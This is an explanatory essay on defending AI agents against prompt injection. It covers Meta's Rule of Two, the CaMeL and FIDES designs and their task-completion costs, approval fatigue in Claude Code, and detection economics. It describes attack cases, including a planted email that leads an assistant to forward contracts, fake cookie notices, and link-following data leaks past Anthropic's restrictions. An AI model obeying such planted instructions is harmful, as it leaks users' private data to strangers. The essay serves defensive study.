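SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases, has a clean fix. Suppose a library's website takes the surname a visitor types and pastes it into a command, written in the database language SQL, that looks up the visitor's loans. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname may get the database to run it, and could copy or alter every record. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything in the gap as a surname, so the programmers don't have to recognise attacks.

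*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this remedy doesn't carry over to language models. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are more text, and the model treats them as boundaries only to the extent that it was trained to. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

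Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, because it receives instructions and other text in a single stream. This is weaker evidence that models must remain easier to fool than people, who don't have a separate channel for instructions either. A clerk who hears from both her boss and a fraudster over the same telephone has to work out who is speaking and what authority they have. Models might learn to do this better than current ones do.

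David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. If a model can always be confused in this way, its designer has to limit the damage that can result. One rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing the stranger couldn't. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

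### Removing one of three abilities

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He lists more than a dozen products in which people had found such attacks. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out rather than making the model harder to fool. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

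Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following within a session:

- untrustworthy inputs
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The last ability is broader than Willison's because it also includes actions like deleting a file.

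Suppose Maria's assistant summarises her new emails every morning and sends the summary to her manager. A stranger sends her an email that tells the assistant to forward her contracts to an outside address, and this fools the model 5% of the time. If the stranger sends the same email to 1,000 people with such assistants, and nothing limits what the assistants can do, about 50 of those people will have their contracts leaked.

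Under Meta's rule, Maria could let the assistant read only emails from people she knows. That blocks the stranger's email, but it also blocks emails from new customers, and it fails if a criminal takes over a friend's account. She could instead deny the assistant access to private data, but an email assistant that can't see her inbox isn't much use. The most practical choice is to let it write to her manager without asking, but require Maria's approval before it writes to anyone else. The model still follows the planted instructions 5% of the time, but the contracts don't leave the company unless Maria approves the message.

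### Planning before reading

A restriction on outside contact is often too crude. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected instruction can still cause it to send sensitive data in a plausible message. A finer restriction would depend on where the information in each message came from and who chose the recipient.

Willison proposed a design in 2023 that uses two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides what to do. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built on this design in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL in detail. The privileged model writes a short program before the quarantined model reads the emails, and an ordinary interpreter then runs it. For Maria, the program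 would fetch the new messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to her manager.

The stranger's instructions reach only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that an injection can't add an action to such an agent's plan. This holds no matter how easily the quarantined model is fooled, so repeatedly rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

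But the attacker may be able to change the information that the plan uses. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to send meeting minutes to the address Bob gave in a group chat. If a stranger has posted a false address there, the plan is correct but the minutes go to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of information came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a set of rules. One rule could refuse any address that came from an untrusted source.

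Some tasks can't be planned without looking at the data. If Maria wants a calendar entry whenever somebody requests a meeting, the planner has to know whether anyone has. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A stranger can still cause a false "yes" and get a meeting onto the calendar, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions.

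Even with FIDES, an outsider who can see which actions an agent takes may learn something from them. Preventing this completely would rule out too many useful actions, according to Costa and colleagues. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that records that track data, but not the decisions based on it, aren't enough to protect every plan. If Maria's program forwards a file whenever an email is "urgent", a stranger can make it send the file by writing an urgent email, even though the file and its recipient both come from trusted sources.

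### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. Against an unprotected agent built on GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded, compared with none when FIDES was used with its rules switched on. The test was somewhat favourable to FIDES, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly those fields in which the benchmark plants attacks. A company would have to decide which fields to trust, and the guarantee wouldn't cover attacks through a field it trusted by mistake.

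The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Across the four kinds of task, the unprotected agent completed about 84% on average and FIDES 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in using the system. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. But most of the failures the researchers inspected were by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent.

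That is a serious limitation for the accounts clerk's job, since an invoice is a stranger's request for money. A rule against acting on any such request would block honest payments along with fraudulent ones. The clerk's employer solves this by using call-backs and supplier records to confirm the details with a trusted source before anyone pays. An agent could do the same, but someone would have to design the procedure for each kind of task.

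CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL's rules blocked most of the rest. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on these rules halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. The paper also presents an agent that runs on software with machine-checked security proofs. That agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL's design to several cooperating agents, calls the reduction in completed tasks comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning would reduce the number of failed plans, but the rules would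 still block tasks that depend on obeying untrusted text.

Planning in advance is hardest for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it can't know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives for what the agent might find, such as a cookie notice to close. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add an action, but could sometimes choose among the planned ones. For example, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website.

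Checks of this kind also slow agents down substantially, which makes them less practical where users expect quick answers, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

Some of the organisational safeguards can be built into the plan. The system that Nikolaou and colleagues add to CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs. It can require, for instance, that the agent get a person's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out that step, the system rejects it and explains the problem to the planner, which can try again. In a test, the system caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose those plans to show what CaMeL's rules miss, so the test doesn't measure how often the extra check would be needed.

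### Where the limits fall short

Many people want agents that break Meta's rule. An assistant that reads incoming email, looks things up in private files and answers customers has all three abilities, and would be much less useful if it lost any of them. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit within the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody there to approve their actions. It suggests that an agent can sometimes change abilities partway through a session. For example, an agent might search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files.

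OpenAI took a similar approach with Lockdown Mode, which it released in June 2026. According to Willison, the mode uses fixed rules to limit ChatGPT's outgoing connections, so no model has to judge whether a connection is safe. OpenAI's head of security recommended it for people at high risk and acknowledged that it makes the product less capable. Willison infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

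Approval by a person can also become a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for an automated check. Anthropic sells the product, and people may be less careful in a practice environment than with their own files. The result still suggests that asking for approval every few minutes protects very little. An automated check could handle the routine requests, leaving people to decide only the few that matter most.

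That check would still miss 11% of such commands. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against it, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

Limits on a model's actions don't stop it from passing on false information. The stranger's email might make the quarantined model falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and Maria's manager might then pay the wrong person. The attacker would have manipulated a human through the assistant. Naming the sender of each statement in the summary would help, because the manager could see that the news came from a stranger. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants the harmful answer itself, so limiting the chatbot's tools makes no difference.

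An agent with only two of the abilities isn't always safe either. Fogel, whose talk Poireault reported, said researchers had already shown attacks that work with two. In *New prompt injection papers*, an online discussion from November 2025, Willison objects that untrusted inputs combined with the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a company's help page could be tricked into publishing a fraudster's phone number. Meta claims only that its rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection, and advises developers to combine it with other protections.

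The limits can also have flaws. Anthropic had restricted which web pages Claude could open, so that it couldn't send private information out inside a web address. The researcher Ayush Paul found that Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened, and that its choice of links could give information away. According to Willison, this revealed a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw. In a 2025 case, Salesforce's list of trusted websites still included an address whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered it and showed that they could use it to collect customer data.

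These are ordinary software flaws, and repairs to them tend to last. A company can list the routes by which data leaves its system, which it can't do for all the ways to word a deceptive email. But each new tool may add a route. Willison warns that developers can't protect users who combine tools from different companies, because the combination may have all three abilities even if no single tool does.

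### Making retries expensive

In the earlier comparison, the model was an easier target than the person because attackers could retry freely, even though each attempt on the model was less likely to work. Detection can reverse that result. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a failed attempt to use a tool may be an early sign of an attack.

Let p be the chance that an attempt works, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker's account closed. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

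p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is still 0.1% and d is 2%, this is just under 5%, compared with 63% for 1,000 undetected attempts and 14% for three attempts on the person. The system now does better than the person, even though the model itself is no harder to fool and the detector misses 98% of failed attempts.

The advantage disappears if accounts are easy to replace. An attacker with 20 accounts would succeed about 62% of the time. Verifying users' identities or charging for accounts would make extra accounts more expensive, though criminals sometimes use stolen accounts. A stricter detector would also help, but it would close more honest users' accounts. If each honest request had a 0.01% chance of triggering it, about one in ten honest users who made 1,000 requests would lose their account.

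Limiting accounts works less well against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need one. The stranger only has to email Maria, and can use many addresses. The assistant's provider could look for similar planted text across all its customers' mailboxes, which would expose a mass mailing more easily than a single carefully written message. The stranger could also set up their own account and mailbox to rehearse on the assistant. The provider might notice that account receiving repeated injections, but not if the stranger rehearses on a downloaded model instead.
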